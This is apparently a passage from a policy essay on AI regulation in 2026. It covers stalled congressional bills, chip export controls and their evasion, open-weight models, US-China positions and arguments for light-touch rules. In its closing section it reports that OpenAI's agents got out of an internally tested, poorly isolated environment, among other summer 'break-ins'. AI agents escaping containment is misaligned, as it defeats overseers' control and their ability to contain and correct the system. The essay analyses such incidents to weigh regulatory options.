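None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced FRONTIER, had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December. His co-author, Lori Trahan, then revised the bill without him. Her version adds duties on recursive self-improvement and would override only weaker state laws. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

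The next Congress will be friendlier, but Trump will still be president. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September he called existing powers adequate, suggesting he wouldn't sign new rules. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

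States may act sooner. In November, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI and independent monitors inside companies. These are still proposals, but they would be stronger than anything in SB 53.

### Chips and leakage

A limit on compute works only if the authority knows where the chips are. Inspectors could easily find the big data centres in the United States, but they would need the companies' records to tell whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

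US export controls on chips are the longest-running test of a binding limit on AI abroad. They have applied to the most advanced chips since October 2022 and show two problems.

One problem with the chip export controls is evasion. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It restricted trade with Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026. Chinese developers could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them in foreign data centres. Commerce issued a rule against that on 16 November, four years after the controls began.

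The other problem is that governments change their minds. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, Tencent's chips could reach FRONTIER's threshold in about eight days at full speed, or about three weeks in practice. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

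The US government had approved the export of more chips than could easily be smuggled, although smuggling gets most of the attention. The controls depended at least as much on the government's willingness to restrict exports as on its ability to catch smugglers. Members of Congress now want to write some of the controls into the annual defence bill, which would make them harder for a president to relax. One proposal would permanently ban China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

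The chip controls are still useful despite leaks, because a developer that has to rent chips through intermediaries pays more and can suddenly lose access. But a treaty to halt superintelligence would need much tighter control than a policy meant to keep a lead, which can succeed despite some smuggling.

### Models that anyone can download

Washington could take Fable 5 offline because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and change the models. Once people have copies, an order to withdraw a model works only on those who choose to obey it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a proposed shutdown law, the AI Kill Switch Act. Such a law would have the same problem, because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's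 machine.

For open-weight models, an authority therefore has to act before release. It can do that with a company in its own country. An American licensing requirement wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that Americans then download, although the US government could forbid American businesses to use them.

Open weights also affect how long a pause on the leading developers could last. If open models trailed the frontier by a year and kept advancing, after a year anyone could download a model as capable as those the pause had frozen. By then, the authority would have had to extend the pause to developers of open models or give up most of the benefit. A halt to training above a threshold would cover both kinds of developer, which is an argument for limiting training rather than release.

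### What Washington and Beijing object to

The Trump administration rejects a slowdown mainly because of China. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy, says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that there is "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries if America slowed down. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, also opposes a pause. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN.

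Kupor makes a good argument against one country slowing down alone, and Gan's model of a rival that keeps racing supports it. But the argument doesn't apply to limits that both countries accept and can verify, such as those proposed in the AI 2040 plan and the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute. An official who thinks verification is impossible would have to argue that separately.

The Chinese government objects mostly to who sets the limits. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. To Beijing, US chip controls look like such measures. The controls give Washington some control over Chinese compute, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that any American proposal for a pause is a way to stay ahead.

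Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell wants a secure line modelled on the one between Washington and Moscow, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Such a line could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, but it wouldn't limit what either of them builds. Washington and Moscow agreed to their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. But other countries could detect most of the tests that the treaty banned, and they can't yet detect a training run nearly as well.

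### The case for a light touch

Technology scholars at the Cato Institute, which also published the brief on Japan's reactors, favour what they call a light touch. They say governments should apply existing law, such as that on fraud and negligence, and write new rules only for specific harms that existing law doesn't cover. They point to the internet in the 1990s, when the US government mostly left a new technology alone and American companies came to dominate it. They argue that broad rules write today's guesses into law and benefit companies that can afford lawyers.

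The history of recombinant DNA partly supports them. The early rules guarded against dangers that scientists later judged small, and they delayed university teams while a private company went ahead. NIH could relax its guidelines fairly easily because they were conditions on grants. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. If it had written the 1976 precautions into law, they might have lasted much longer.

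Amuse on X raises a more practical worry about a shortage of inspectors. If only three firms qualified to inspect frontier models and each appointment took nine months, a model would be delayed three times as long as the longest wait in Amodei's plan, even though no legislator had voted for that delay. Under FRONTIER, federal auditors would have to report every year on whether there were enough inspectors, which would reveal a shortage but not fix it.

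The June suspension also supports the case for light-touch regulation. Customers lost two models for nearly three weeks over a danger that officials didn't explain in their letter, and the government then decided which organisations could regain access to one of them early. Supporters of a regulator with the power to block models should want it to publish its standards and reasons.

But much of this case assumes harms that people can see and survive. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI. He offers aviation as a model, saying that America promoted flying and safety at the same time. It did, but an American airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the government has certified the design. An AI regulator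 with the same power would look a lot like the one in Schiff's bill.

Clayton has since moved slightly towards rules. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he says that a company is responsible if its AI hacks a website, and his task force is considering mandatory incident reports. It is due to advise the president around the beginning of February 2027. Within the previous year, the same administration had helped to defeat a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House gave the bill that label in February 2026. The bill died in the state senate, although a Republican had written it.

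### How little the law has held back

By early December 2026, American officials had taken two models offline for less than three weeks and limited the first release of another. European officials had apparently sent out questions. No authority is known to have stopped or slowed a training run, although chip controls may have done so at Chinese companies.

Opponents of binding limits can't fairly count this as a failure, because almost none of these laws were meant to slow development. SB 53 was in force during the summer's break-ins and did not prevent them, but it only requires companies to publish and report, so the break-ins don't show whether laws that restrict development would work.

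The break-ins don't show that stronger limits would have worked either. OpenAI's agents got out during an internal test, so a licence for releasing models would have come too late. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI bill would have been on site and might have noticed that the test wasn't properly isolated, but they might also have missed it, as OpenAI's own staff did. In a letter to the Senate, a coalition of campaign groups treats the summer's incidents as proof that America needs binding standards (ARI, 2026). The incidents are good evidence that voluntary precautions failed, but they don't show that an inspector would have done better.

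The older cases can't show whether binding limits would work on AI, since limits on grants and refrigerants faced far less money and rivalry. A real test would need an authority to hold back a company that wanted to go ahead, while similar companies elsewhere stayed free. People could then see whether the delayed model came out safer, how far rivals got in the meantime, and whether the company moved its work abroad. The European Commission now has the power to order a company to withhold from Europe a model that Americans can use, which would come close to such a test for releases. A test of limits on training will have to wait for a law that covers training.
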